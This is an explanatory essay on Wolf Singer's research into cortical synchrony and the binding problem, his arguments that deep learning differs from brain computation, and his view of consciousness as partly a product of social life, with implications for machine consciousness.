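# Wolf Singer on machine understanding, consciousness and the limits of current AI

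## Singer's brain research and the ideas behind his view of AI, 1989 to 2018

Wolf Singer (born 1943) is a German neuroscientist who studies how the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, processes information. His best-known claim is that neurons in different parts of the cortex cooperate by firing in a shared rhythm. In later life he has applied this research to artificial intelligence. He argues that deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, computes on different principles from a brain, and that human consciousness depends on social life as well as on neurons. The first argument is based on his laboratory work, which includes a hypothesis that other neuroscientists have disputed since the 1990s.

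Singer studied medicine in Munich and Paris and became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt in 1981. He later founded two institutes in the city, the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies in the early 2000s and the Ernst Strüngmann Institute for Neuroscience in 2008. He has been an emeritus professor since 2011 but still heads a working group at the Strüngmann Institute, according to the biography in *Brains versus computers* (2025), Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's announcement of one of his public lectures.

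### Networks, learning and rhythm

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In a feed-forward network, signals pass from layer to layer in one direction only. Each unit responds to a particular combination of active units in the layer before it, so units that detect edges can feed units that detect corners, and those can feed units that detect whole shapes. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

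In a recurrent network, the units also send signals back to one another, so activity circulates and persists, giving the network a short memory. In *Does the Cerebral Cortex Exploit High-Dimensional, Non-linear Dynamics for Information Processing?*, Singer and Lazar (2016) cite an example from anaesthetised cats. Researchers showed the cats three images in a row and trained a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to identify the first image from activity in the visual cortex. The classifier could still identify that image long after it had appeared. The cortex also has feed-forward connections, but its feedback and sideways connections are often more numerous.

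Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are often active together. If someone repeatedly sees a lemon and tastes something sour, the link becomes strong enough for the sight alone to call up the taste. Later experiments refined this Hebbian rule by showing that a connection strengthens if the sending neuron helps to make the receiving neuron fire, and weakens if the sender fires even milliseconds too late to have contributed.

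Backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks, compares the network's answer with the correct one and passes the error back through the layers, adjusting each connection according to its share in the error. Singer and Lazar consider this biologically implausible. Yet Singer writes in *Cortical Dynamics*, a chapter for an MIT Press volume on the neocortex, that the difference in learning is "not crucial" because both kinds of training produce similar results. His case therefore rests mainly on the wiring and the activity it makes possible.

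Much of that activity is rhythmic. An oscillation is a regular rise and fall, like one person clapping steadily. Synchrony is the alignment of several such rhythms, as when a concert audience's scattered applause settles into a common beat. This happens without a conductor because people adjust to the clapping around them. Scientists call this emergence of order from local adjustments self-organization. In Singer's view, cortical rhythms synchronize in the same way, through the connections between neurons.

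### The binding problem

Hebb also suggested that the brain represents an object by an assembly, a temporary group of neurons that are active together. This can be ambiguous when two objects are in view. If one neuron responds to each of the features red, green, square and circle, a red square activates two neurons, and a red square with a green circle activates all four. A green square with a red circle activates the same four neurons at the same rates, so their firing rates carry no information about which colour goes with which shape. How a brain marks which features belong to the same object is called the binding problem.

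One possible solution is to have a separate neuron for every combination of features, such as one for red squares and another for green circles. Neuroscientists call these "cardinal" or "grandmother" cells. But ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and a hundred positions already make 100,000 combinations, and the visual world has so many more features that the brain would run out of neurons.

In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed using time instead. Suppose the red and square neurons fire together at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, while the green and circle neurons fire together at 12, 37 and 62. Every neuron has fired three times, so the rates are equal, but the timing shows which features belong together. If the colours change places, red fires in step with circle and green in step with square. A neuron's rate can still indicate how well a feature matches, while its timing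 indicates which object the feature belongs to. Singer adds that synchronous firing can be detected faster than a change in rate. Cortical neurons fire slowly, so telling a raised rate from an ordinary one may take several hundred milliseconds, whereas a group of simultaneous spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons emit) stands out at once.

The coloured shapes are an easy version of the problem. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, the main critique of Singer's hypothesis, observe that early visual neurons each respond to a small patch of the scene, so red and square can be matched because they are in the same place. Binding parts that lie in different places is harder. In a heap of overlapping arrows, two line segments may have the same colour and lie on the same straight line but belong to different arrows. People tell the arrows apart without effort, and location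 alone cannot explain how.

### The 1989 experiment

Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Singer published the observation that moved von der Malsburg's idea from theory to experiment. They used electrodes to record the spikes of small groups of neurons at separate sites in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. When a suitable bar of light crossed a site's receptive field (the patch of the visual field to which it responds), the neurons there often fired rhythmically, at 40 to 60 cycles per second. To test whether the rhythms at two sites aligned, the team used cross-correlation, which measures how often spikes at the two sites occur with each possible delay between them.

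Neural responses at separate sites could align, with no delay on average, and the degree of alignment depended on what the cat was shown. At sites about 7 millimetres apart, a single long bar sweeping across both receptive fields produced the strongest correlation. Two separate bars moving in the same direction produced a weaker correlation, and two bars moving in opposite directions produced the weakest or none. Each site had a moving bar in its receptive field in every condition, so synchrony appeared to depend on whether the two bits of contour looked like parts of one object.

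### By-product or mechanism?

Shadlen and Movshon had a more ordinary explanation. Earlier recordings by other groups had shown that correlated firing is common in the visual cortex and weakens with distance. A long bar also stimulates the neurons between the two sites, which could synchronize the firing at both. On this reading, synchrony is a by-product of the wiring, and the rest of the brain need not use it.

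The evidence was also thin on the most important point, the long-distance comparison, which came from two cases in the 1989 paper out of a far larger number of recordings. Singer's group found oscillating responses in about half of its recordings, while most other laboratories found them in only 2 to 5 percent of theirs, and nobody could explain the difference. Some critics suspected the anaesthetic. Kreiter and Singer answered them in 1996 with recordings from awake macaques, in which one bar again produced more correlation than two bars of different orientations. But those neurons had overlapping receptive fields, so the experiment added no evidence for the long-distance effect.

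A fair test must compare synchrony when two features belong together with synchrony when they do not, while keeping the stimulus at each recording site the same. Lamme and Spekreijse did this in 1998 with monkeys that viewed a figure against a textured background. Correlation was no higher when both sites fell within the same region than when one fell on the figure and the other on the background. Shadlen and Movshon called this perhaps the most direct test so far, though they conceded that the measured correlations may have been too broad to count as true synchrony. In *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005), Palanca and DeAngelis used partly hidden objects and a wider sample of neurons in a motion-sensitive area, and found that spike synchrony depended little on grouping. These results are strong evidence against the original form of the hypothesis and a more serious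 problem for it than any doubt about anaesthetics.

There is a theoretical difficulty as well. If synchrony is to do any work, the neurons that receive it must be able to distinguish it from chance. Imagine a neuron with ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second. That makes 100 incoming spikes a second, or half a spike per 5 milliseconds on average, and the probability that at least three more spikes follow a given one within 5 milliseconds is

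1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014.

A neuron that responds only to four nearly simultaneous inputs would seldom fire by accident, which favors Singer's view. But Shadlen and Movshon estimate that a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it emits. If it fires 10 times a second and receives 300 spikes each time, about 15 spikes arrive in every window of 5 milliseconds. Every spike then coincides with some other spike, so coincidence no longer distinguishes some spikes from the rest.

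Singer and Lazar read the physiology differently. They describe cortical connections as sparse, and cite simulations in which sparse networks pass on synchronised activity better than scattered activity. A neuron's input branches amplify spikes that arrive together, and during normal processing the neuron sums its inputs over a very short time. If they are right, the cortex could detect synchrony, but it doesn't follow that it uses synchrony to bind features.

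Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that the hypothesis avoids cardinal cells, because a neuron that fires only when the red and square neurons fire together is itself a red-square neuron. Singer replies in *Cortical Dynamics* that no such neuron has to exist, because information stays spread over many neurons from the senses to the muscles, and an assembly at one stage can set off a corresponding assembly at the next. This is a good answer if the timing is preserved between stages.

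A deeper objection remains, which is that synchrony would at most signal the result of binding, without explaining how the brain works out which features belong together. The Hebbian rule gives Singer a partial answer. Features that often occur together acquire stronger connections, and neurons with strong connections synchronise more readily, so the connections determine which features are grouped. This would explain how the brain groups the parts of a long bar, but it is much less clear that it would explain the heap of arrows, where the most similar segments belong to different objects.

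By the 2010s the argument had shifted to the rhythms themselves. Recordings from awake animals showed that they come in brief bursts and change frequency with the stimulus, and some researchers concluded that they were too unsteady to carry a code. Singer and Lazar answered that fast and flexible thought requires unsteady activity. They also revised the theory to say that computation takes place in the complex, rapidly changing activity of the whole recurrent network, and that synchronised oscillations represent its results. The revision accommodates the new data, but it makes the theory harder to refute than Singer's original because both steady and irregular rhythms are now compatible with it. In *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, Singer (2021) added that neurons can also synchronise without a sustained oscillation, which somewhat weakens the complaint that other laboratories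 rarely found one.

Experiments on living brains may never settle the matter, because it is almost impossible to alter the oscillations without altering something else. The group turned to simulation for this reason, according to the Ernst Struengmann Institute's *Singer Lab*, and that work led to an artificial network of oscillating units in 2025.

Part of Singer's comparison of brains with AI would hold even if Shadlen and Movshon are right. The cortex has abundant recurrent connections that purely feed-forward networks lack, and this difference is a matter of anatomy. But Singer would lose a large part of his account of what the connections are for, and with it much of the reason to think that a machine without cortical rhythms lacks something important.

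### The Vatican workshop of 2016

Two months after the paper with Lazar appeared, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences held a workshop in the Vatican called "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence". Singer signed the academy's *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016), as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The signatories judged that AI remained "far from human" and saw no sign of an imminent "run-away intelligence with a will of its own". They were more worried about lost jobs, rising inequality and a new arms race, and they asked for AI software to be tested for safety and ethics before release, much as cars are crash-tested. They did not discuss cortical rhythms or recurrent wiring in the statement.

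## Why Singer held that deep learning does not work like a brain, 2019 to 2021

In May 2019 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences held another conference on AI, and this time Singer drew on his brain research. His contribution became a chapter, *Differences Between Natural and Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2021), in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*. In it, Singer argues that deep learning programs share one important principle with the brain but lack several others. These programs had by then beaten the best human Go players, and many people took such feats as evidence that they work as brains do.

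### Inherited and installed knowledge

Singer writes that organisms and robots both need an internal model of their surroundings and must adapt their actions to the conditions they meet. An organism inherits much of its model. Evolution selected it over many generations, and the organism carries it in its genes and, from birth, in the anatomy of its nervous system. Experience and practice then refine it. A machine's model instead comes from engineers, who fit it to the conditions in which they expect the machine to operate.

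Some of the refinement needs no teacher. Babies pick up the building blocks of language by noticing what regularly occurs together, and the Hebbian rule is enough for that. Other learning needs feedback, as when someone tells a child that dogs, sharks and eagles are all called animals and corrects the wrong guesses. For this, a few centres deep in the brain send out what Singer calls a "now print" signal when an action or thought has turned out well. Connections that were active shortly before still carry a molecular trace of their activity, and the signal turns that trace into a lasting change.

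Singer's argument relies only in a limited sense on embodiment, the view that a mind needs a body through which to sense and act. Practice requires action, and the "now print" signal depends on how actions turn out. But Singer is comparing organisms with robots, which also have bodies, and the difference he draws is in how each came to have its model. He does not claim anywhere in the chapter that a system without a body could not think.

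That contrast fits a factory robot well, though Singer admits that he is no specialist in robotics and only assumes that most useful robots are hard-wired. It fits learning machines much less well. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random connections and random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It found standard corner sequences that human professionals use, and later came to favor some that nobody had known. The engineers supplied the rules and a network layout suited to the grid of the board, which is more like an inherited anatomy than an installed model of the game.

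Still, someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play only 182,500, less than a twenty-fifth of 4.9 million. People cannot have evolved to play Go, but they presumably inherit general abilities to see and plan, which a network that starts with random connections has to learn from nothing. This inheritance may well explain why people learn from so few examples, but Singer gives no reason why a machine could not make up for lacking it with more practice.

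### Dedicated cells and assemblies

Singer's main argument is about relations. The world seems to consist of a fairly small set of components that keep combining in new ways, like the letters of an alphabet in literature, so a brain saves effort by representing the components and the relations between them.

Feed-forward wiring can represent a relation with a dedicated "cardinal" cell. Suppose that neurons A and B each pass one unit of excitation to a third neuron, which fires only when its total input exceeds 1.5 units. The third neuron then fires only when A and B are active together, so it represents "A with B". Singer thinks that brains and deep learning share this principle. It is fast and stable, and molluscs, insects and vertebrates all evolved it.

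Representing combinations of features with dedicated cells requires a cell for each combination, and 1,000 features already make 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Assemblies avoid this problem by reusing the same 1,000 units. According to Singer, brains use both methods, while deep learning relies almost entirely on dedicated cells.

Assemblies have drawbacks too. For every pair of the 1,000 units to interact directly, the network needs 499,500 two-way connections, one per pair, so assemblies save connections only for combinations of three or more units. Two assemblies that are active at once can also merge, which is the binding problem again.

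More seriously, the arithmetic applies only to networks that give each combination its own cell. Deep networks instead use distributed codes, in which an object corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten units that can be on or off can represent ten objects if each object has its own unit, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each has its own pattern.

Singer thought that feed-forward networks would need an "astronomically large number of nodes" to cope with real-world relations. They would need that many if they used a separate node for every arrangement, but feed-forward wiring does not require this. Go is a good test, since it is all about relations between stones. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or roughly 10¹⁷² (some of them illegal). No network could have a node for each. Silver and colleagues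 trained AlphaGo Zero on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, about 1.4 billion in all. Almost every position in a new game was absent from its training, yet it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

A distributed code can still confuse two objects whose patterns overlap, so Singer could appeal to the binding problem. But he does not discuss the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, which gave engineers a way to handle relations. For each word in a text, it computes how relevant every other word is and mixes their representations accordingly.

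In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it was tired", "it" might score 2 for relevance with "dog" and 0 with "ball". The network turns scores into shares by raising the number e (about 2.72) to each score and dividing by the total. If only these two words are counted, "dog" gets e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and "ball" gets 0.12. If the sentence ends with "until it burst" instead, the shares can reverse without any change in the network's connections. A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words, but the network computes their relations as it processes the text, so no pair needs a dedicated cell. This temporary association of components is what Singer wanted assemblies to provide, and it requires neither recurrent connections nor a shared rhythm.

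### Stones in a pond

Singer also thinks that recurrent networks can compute in a way that has no counterpart in a stack of layers, and he explains it with a pond. When several stones fall into the water at different places and moments, their waves interfere and form a complicated pattern that depends on the size, speed, position and timing of every stone. A trained classifier can use measurements of the water's movement at several points to determine which stones fell, where and in what order. After a while the waves die down and the pond is ready for the next stones.

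In a recurrent network, the stimuli are like stones thrown into water, and the circulating activity is like the water. Describing the network's state at one moment takes one number per unit, so a network of 1,000 units has a state with 1,000 dimensions. A stimulus moves that state along a path through those dimensions. Engineers call this technique reservoir computing or liquid computing. One of its two attractions is memory, because the activity continues after the stimulus ends, just as activity in the cat's visual cortex still carried information about an image after it had disappeared.

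The other is that hard distinctions become easy. Suppose a device should respond when exactly one of two stones has fallen, but not when both or neither have. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence for each stone cannot do this, because two stones always provide more evidence than one. But at a spot in the pond where the crests from one stone meet the troughs from the other, the water moves if only one stone falls and stays flat if both or neither do, so a single gauge there solves the problem. Mathematically, the pond has projected the stimuli into a space with more dimensions, where a simple boundary separates them.

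Unlike a pond, the cortex is never still. Singer proposes that its spontaneous activity reflects everything the network has learned about which features go together, since that knowledge is stored in the strength of the connections. When signals arrive from the eyes, the activity settles into whichever state best reconciles them with the stored knowledge. This has to happen within about 250 milliseconds, because people move their eyes about four times a second. Singer explains the speed by proposing that different stimuli send the activity along different paths, which the brain can tell apart well before the activity settles. He concedes that few experiments had tested these ideas, though he found the results encouraging.

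The pond is a poor model of this last part because it responds to the hundredth stone exactly as it did to the first, and only the classifier learns. Singer similarly complains that most artificial reservoirs have fixed connections, no delays and no inhibitory neurons, although inhibitory neurons make up a fifth of the neurons in a natural network. He cites simulations in which a recurrent network performed substantially better once its connections could learn.

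Speaking in Vienna in February 2020, Singer used pendulums instead of a pond as his analogy. Three pendulums that swing separately are easy to describe, but their motion becomes nearly chaotic when a rubber band connects them. A brain would be like millions of these connected pendulums. IMBA's *Wunderwerk Gehirn* (2020), the host institute's report on the evening, quotes Singer as saying that the brain organises itself without a conductor.

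Singer also uses self-organization in his argument about AI, since he supposes in the chapter that most robots lack it. He has a point about activity from moment to moment, because the units within a layer of a plain feed-forward network do not influence one another and so cannot settle into a common state. The contrast is weaker for learning. AlphaGo Zero learned which corner sequences to play without being told. It did have a central measure of success, the result of each game, but by Singer's own account the brain has something similar in the few deep centres whose "now print" signal reaches the whole forebrain.

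### Three obstacles for engineers

Singer considered recurrent networks powerful and thought engineers had made so little use of them partly because of how computers work. Neurons influence one another all at once, while a conventional digital computer carries out its operations in sequence and can only approximate this simultaneous interaction.

Recurrent networks are also unstable. If 100 units are active and each activates 0.9 others on average, only about 12 are active after 20 steps, and activity soon dies out. If each activates 1.1 others, about 673 are active after 20 steps, and activity grows out of control, as in an epileptic seizure. Brains keep this average just below the critical value of 1 with the help of inhibitory neurons, automatic adjustment of connection strengths, and systems that regulate how excitable the whole network is. An engineer would have to build equivalents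 of these mechanisms to keep an artificial recurrent network stable.

Finally, there was no satisfactory hardware for Hebbian connections. Singer adds that a network binding features by synchrony would also need small oscillating circuits.

These difficulties were real, but they concern computing resources. Software can apply a Hebbian rule on any computer, if slowly. Modern chips can update many units in parallel, but they must compute the states of a recurrent network in order, because each state depends on the one before it. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time*, describe the related problem of "locking", in which standard training cannot adjust any connection until the whole run is over and the error has travelled back through it. They also name several experimental chips built to imitate networks of spiking neurons,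 including SpiNNaker and Loihi, on which they hope to run learning rules that avoid this problem.

### Can backpropagation train a recurrent network?

Singer writes that backpropagation cannot train recurrent networks because it "lacks sensitivity to temporal relations". This is wrong, since engineers routinely train them with a method called backpropagation through time, which Bellec and colleagues describe as the gold standard for such networks. The method unrolls the network's loop into a stack of layers, one for each moment, all with the same connections. The error then passes back through the layers from later moments to earlier ones.

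A network with one unit is enough to show that backpropagation can learn a relation between an event and a later moment, which Singer thought it could not detect. The unit's activity at each step is w times its previous activity, plus any new input. It receives an input of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, and its target activity at the third step is 1. With w = 0.5 the activity goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, so the final value is 0.75 too low. The final value is w², so its rate of change with respect to w is 2w, which is 1 here. Backpropagation multiplies the error by this rate and raises w in proportion. With a learning rate of 0.2, w becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.65, and the third value rises to about 0.42. After more rounds w approaches 1, and the unit has learned to retain the input.

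Singer could have said with good reason that *brains* cannot learn by backpropagation through time. Error signals would have to travel backwards through time and from the receiving neuron to the sender, which Bellec and colleagues agree is unrealistic. Singer refers to work by Bellec's group, apparently this same paper, as a promising attempt to train recurrent networks. In the group's method, e-prop, each connection keeps a running trace of its recent activity, and a separate learning signal indicates how well the network is performing. The change in a connection is the product of the signal and the trace, summed over all moments. With ideal learning signals, this exactly equals the result of backpropagation through time, and the group found that simpler, biologically plausible signals often come surprisingly close.

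Singer's "now print" account also combines a trace at the connection with a signal that arrives from elsewhere. Nobody yet knows how error signals act on the brain's connections, but if the brain does learn by something like e-prop, it approximates the method that Singer contrasts with it. That would be consistent with his earlier remark that the difference in learning is "not crucial", but the chapter's case would then depend even more on wiring and dynamics.

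### AlphaGo without recurrence

Singer acknowledges that some AI systems borrow from recurrent networks. His example is long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design whose units can hold a value over many steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997. The example fits poorly with his remark about training, because engineers train LSTM networks with backpropagation through time. He also says that AlphaGo uses LSTM, and he cites DeepMind's papers on the program's successors.

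The papers do not support Singer's claim. AlphaGo Zero combines a feed-forward network, built from convolutional layers (which apply the same small detectors all over the board), with a tree search that tries out possible continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies its successor, AlphaZero, which has the same basic design, to chess, shogi and Go. Neither system needs a circulating memory, because the network receives the last eight board positions at once. For Go, the input is 17 grids of numbers: eight with the player's stones, eight with the opponent's, and one that marks whose turn it is. The network does not receive earlier positions, but in Go the current board contains nearly everything that matters.

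This mistake matters because the example counts against Singer's argument. He presents AlphaGo as a case where engineers had to add recurrence to feed-forward networks, but the system beat every human player without it.

The results partly support Singer, though. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, choosing moves without search, had only 3,055. A single pass through the layers was therefore far from enough, and most of the superhuman strength came from going over the position repeatedly. An ordinary search program outside the network handled this repetition, with no feedback between the units. A machine can therefore get the benefit of repetition without the recurrent wiring that a brain may need for it.

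The program was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well and that DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. People do not have to learn every new game from nothing, and the inherited model Singer described is one plausible reason.

### From a difference to a limit

Most of the chapter holds up as an account of the cortex. Bellec and colleagues, who come to the subject from computer science, also describe the brain's architecture as fundamentally different from that of feed-forward deep networks. They note that recurrent networks tend to do better at tasks that unfold in time, such as recognising speech or controlling movement. It is less certain whether the cortex uses its dynamics as Singer describes.

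Singer's general reason for suspecting that brains follow different principles is that they solve some tasks very fast with very slow components and little energy. That is a good reason to think the brain's method is efficient, but it does not show that machines using a different method, with faster components and more electricity, must fall short. Only the combinatorial explosion would have limited what feed-forward networks can do, and distributed codes remove it. Singer mostly goes no further than the milder claim that AI exploits the potential of recurrent networks "only marginally", and he calls it premature to discuss whether machines could be conscious.

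The press used stronger language. ESI's *Wolf Singer*, his page at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, lists an item from the *Wiener Zeitung* of 14 February 2020, three days after the Vienna talk, with a headline that describes computers as "himmelweit weg" (worlds away) from intelligence. A headline is weak evidence of what a scientist said, even if it contains quotation marks, and IMBA's report on the talk does not mention AI. On 13 November the *Humanistischer Pressedienst*, a German news service, ran an item about how intelligent artificial intelligence is. Singer spoke on the subject at an online symposium the next day. The programme, Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Wo sitzt der Geist?* (2020), gives his talk a title that refers only to explaining how technical and biological systems differ.

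## Consciousness as a product of social life, and what a machine would need, 2019 to 2025

Singer ends his 2021 chapter with an argument about machines that hardly depends on wiring. He thinks that much of what people call consciousness comes from living among other people, so a machine that matched the functions of a single human brain would still lack part of it. He had already set out the full reasoning in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2019).

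The hard problem is the question of why and how physical processes give rise to subjective experience. A scientist could trace everything that happens in someone's brain as they taste a lemon and still not know why it tastes of anything. Philosophers call felt qualities such as this taste qualia. Singer hopes only to "soften" the problem.

Singer begins by separating several meanings of "conscious". It can mean being awake and aware of one's surroundings, as many species are. It can also mean processing a stimulus so that one can report or remember it, and he thinks all mammals and probably all vertebrates have something like this. Some animals also recognise themselves in a mirror, or can imagine what another animal has in mind. But only humans, as far as anyone knows, reflect on themselves, hold themselves responsible and know that they are conscious.

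### From a shared meal to an immaterial self

Singer's argument starts with priors, his term for the stored knowledge that the brain uses to interpret what it senses. People are unaware of the priors they got from evolution and early childhood, so they take the resulting perceptions as real. They can question some perceptions that rest on later learning, because they can recall part of what they learned.

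Singer then introduces "social realities", a term he takes from the philosopher John Searle. These include fairness, greed, shame, laws and belief systems, which are immaterial and take at least two people to create. He imagines cave dwellers sharing food around a fire, some more generously than others. Once enough of the group have noticed this and confirmed it to one another, they name generosity and later represent it in rituals and works of art. Though immaterial, generosity now influences what people do.

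People who grow up among social realities absorb them as priors, mostly without noticing. They come to see both the world and themselves as partly material and partly immaterial. They notice their own thoughts and decisions but have no access to the neurons behind them. Since they already know that invisible things can be powerful, they suppose that an invisible agent does the thinking and deciding. Other people report the same experience, the group finds names for it, and the shared idea also becomes a prior. It then enters the self-model, the brain's representation of the person it belongs to.

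In Singer's view, the mind seems impossible to derive from the brain because people perceive themselves through priors they cannot inspect. He rejects substance dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate substances. He argues that an immaterial self could move the body only by exchanging energy with the brain, and that anything with energy is part of the physical world.

Singer describes this history as two phase transitions. Physicists use the term for changes such as the freezing of water, in which many interacting parts gain a property that none has alone. In the biological transition, interactions between neurons gave rise to perception, thought and action, and in the cultural one, interactions between thinking agents gave rise to social realities. Each new level also changes the one beneath it. For example, growing up under a set of laws shapes a person's brain. Singer suspects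 that the hard problem looks insoluble because researchers have considered only the biological transition.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The claim that perception depends on priors is well supported by experiments. Singer admits that validating the rest is beyond his competence, including how social realities arise and whether they shape self-perception. He suggests that other disciplines may already have confirmed some of it, but names no study. The comparison to phase transitions is also only an analogy so far. Physicists can measure the temperature at which water freezes, but Singer offers no measure of when a group of agents has acquired a culture. Without one, it would be hard to decide whether a group of machines had done so.

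### The Berlin lecture of 1996

Singer had held the idea that consciousness is a product of social life for more than twenty years. In December 1996 he spoke in Berlin on the centenary of the death of Emil du Bois-Reymond, a physiologist who had declared in 1872 that nobody would ever explain consciousness from its material conditions. In the published lecture, *Bewußtsein, etwas „Neues, bis dahin Unerhörtes“* (Singer, 1997), he already described consciousness as a social reality.

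Singer pointed out that the evolutionarily newer areas of the cortex receive their input mainly from older areas, much as the older areas receive theirs from the senses. The newer areas therefore work like an inner eye, and a brain that has them can register its own processing and communicate it to another brain. He proposed that people come to experience themselves as individuals with intentions and feelings only through this dialogue.

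A child has this dialogue with the adults who raise it. The dialogue takes place before the age from which people have conscious memories, so the self seems always to have been there. The lecture explained this impression by the forgetting of those early years, but by 2019 the broader idea of implicit priors had replaced that explanation.

Singer also reasoned that if culture shapes the experience of being a self, people from other cultures probably experience themselves differently, as our ancestors probably did. Anthropologists could test this inference. He added that even if researchers found the neural basis of consciousness, they would have established only the conditions that make it possible.

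### Two routes for a machine

Singer calls the debate on machine consciousness premature in the 2021 chapter. He still predicts that artificial agents will lack "the immaterial dimensions of our self-model", even if they one day have functions like those of an individual human brain, which he does not expect soon.

Singer sees two ways machines could acquire them. People could raise the machines like children in human communities, so that they absorbed human culture into their self-models. This would require emotional bonding as well as passing on explicit knowledge. Or the machines could interact with one another and go through their own cultural evolution.

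Neither route requires living tissue, so the argument does not rule out machine consciousness in principle. It also does not rule out simpler kinds of awareness. Singer calls it "clearly untenable" to deny that animals are conscious. If a mouse can be aware without human culture, a machine's lack of that culture does not show that it is unaware.

In the chapter, Singer blurs this distinction by counting the qualia of subjective experience as part of the social dimension. Taken literally, that would mean a dog with no share in human culture could not feel pain. He had made a narrower, more defensible claim in *Consciousness as a social phenomenon*, part of a 2015 paper. There he wrote that the puzzle was people's awareness that they perceive and feel, and he readily accepted that animals perceive and feel too.

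### Conscious processing as a state of the network

Singer has a separate account of simpler awareness, based on his laboratory work. Conscious and unconscious processing seem to engage much the same brain regions, so he looks for the difference in the state of the network. People experience the contents of consciousness as present together and related to one another. Singer proposes that recurrent circuits achieve this by briefly synchronising activity across large parts of the cortex. The ability to report an experience would then follow from this integration, because the language areas are so well connected. Animals that cannot speak could still have the experience.

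His group had found some support in cats. When each eye is shown a different pattern, the cat perceives only one at a time. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded just as strongly to the unperceived pattern, but those responding to the perceived one were better synchronised.

In a later experiment, Jaan Aru, Singer and colleagues found evidence that fast "gamma" rhythms in the visual cortex are not the mark of conscious perception. They recorded from electrodes over this area while patients tried to recognise faces that were hard to see. The researchers made the faces more visible either by improving the image or by giving the patients prior knowledge. If gamma rhythms marked conscious perception, they should have increased in both cases, but they increased only when the image improved. In *It's Not Just About the Contents*, a commentary on Singer's 2015 paper, Noreika likewise objected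 that gamma synchrony across the brain seems neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness. Singer had concluded by then that consciousness has no unique neural correlate. It seems safer to attribute to him the view that consciousness needs highly integrated, complex activity than the view that it needs one particular rhythm.

Whether a computer simulation of such activity would count as the real thing depends on what the activity consists of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, compares two cases. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, because a hurricane consists of moving air and water, whereas a simulated calculator really does add, because adding consists only of the right logical steps. Singer usually describes synchrony by its function, which is to relate contents quickly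 and flexibly. That makes his brain states look more like the calculator, and if so, a machine could in principle have them.

### Does this explain experience?

Singer can perhaps explain why someone with a toothache believes that the pain belongs to an immaterial mind. But the tooth would hurt even if that person had never thought about mind and matter. The hard problem is to explain why it hurts at all, and the same problem arises for a dog with a bad tooth.

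In *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy*, Singer (2025) returns to the subject with a long survey of scientific and philosophical theories. He again grants awareness to animals, and adds that people readily attribute consciousness to babies before they can speak. He writes that this kind of awareness does not seem to pose a special problem, since it is one of many abilities that an observer can identify from outside. Many philosophers would say that he passes over the hard problem here. An observer can establish that an animal detects and avoids damage, but that does not explain why doing so feels like something.

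Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett hold that no further fact needs explaining, because qualia, as people usually conceive of them, do not exist. The task is then to explain why people are convinced that they do, and on that view Singer's theory addresses the right question. Singer cites Dennett as having expressed related views, but he does not say outright that qualia are an illusion. Without that claim, his theory explains a belief about experience but not experience itself.

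Singer concedes that his account does not remove the conflict between scientific evidence and the intuition that the mind is something separate, just as a visual illusion persists for people who know how it works. He hopes that people will get used to the conflict, as they have to the discovery that matter and energy are equivalent. He also notes that most if not all of the evidence for current theories of the neural basis of consciousness is only correlative.

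In the paper, Singer now writes that the "most likely reason" why mental processes seem independent of the brain is that our brains are opaque to us. We notice the results of neural activity but never the activity itself, so we postulate an agent behind them. Culture still contributes by making the idea of a powerful immaterial agent familiar. The paper does not mention AI, but if opacity is the main cause, a machine that modelled itself without access to its own mechanisms might arrive at a similar idea with little or no upbringing.

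The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a comparable theory, the attention schema theory, which he often presents as an explanation of why people seem to themselves to be conscious. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that, on Graziano's view, AI systems could be as conscious as we are, or as subject to the illusion of being conscious. The same should be true on Singer's view if human consciousness adds only a certain kind of self-model to an animal's awareness.

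### Can a machine get its culture from books?

Large language models complicate this account because they are trained on much of what people have written about fairness, guilt, love and the soul. In Singer's campfire story, people made generosity into something lasting by naming it and representing it in art. Models are trained on such names and works, so they must acquire some social knowledge.

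Singer would probably answer, as he did in the 2021 chapter, that explicit knowledge is not enough without emotional bonding. However many descriptions of shame a model has processed, it lacks a child's experience of feeling ashamed in front of its mother.

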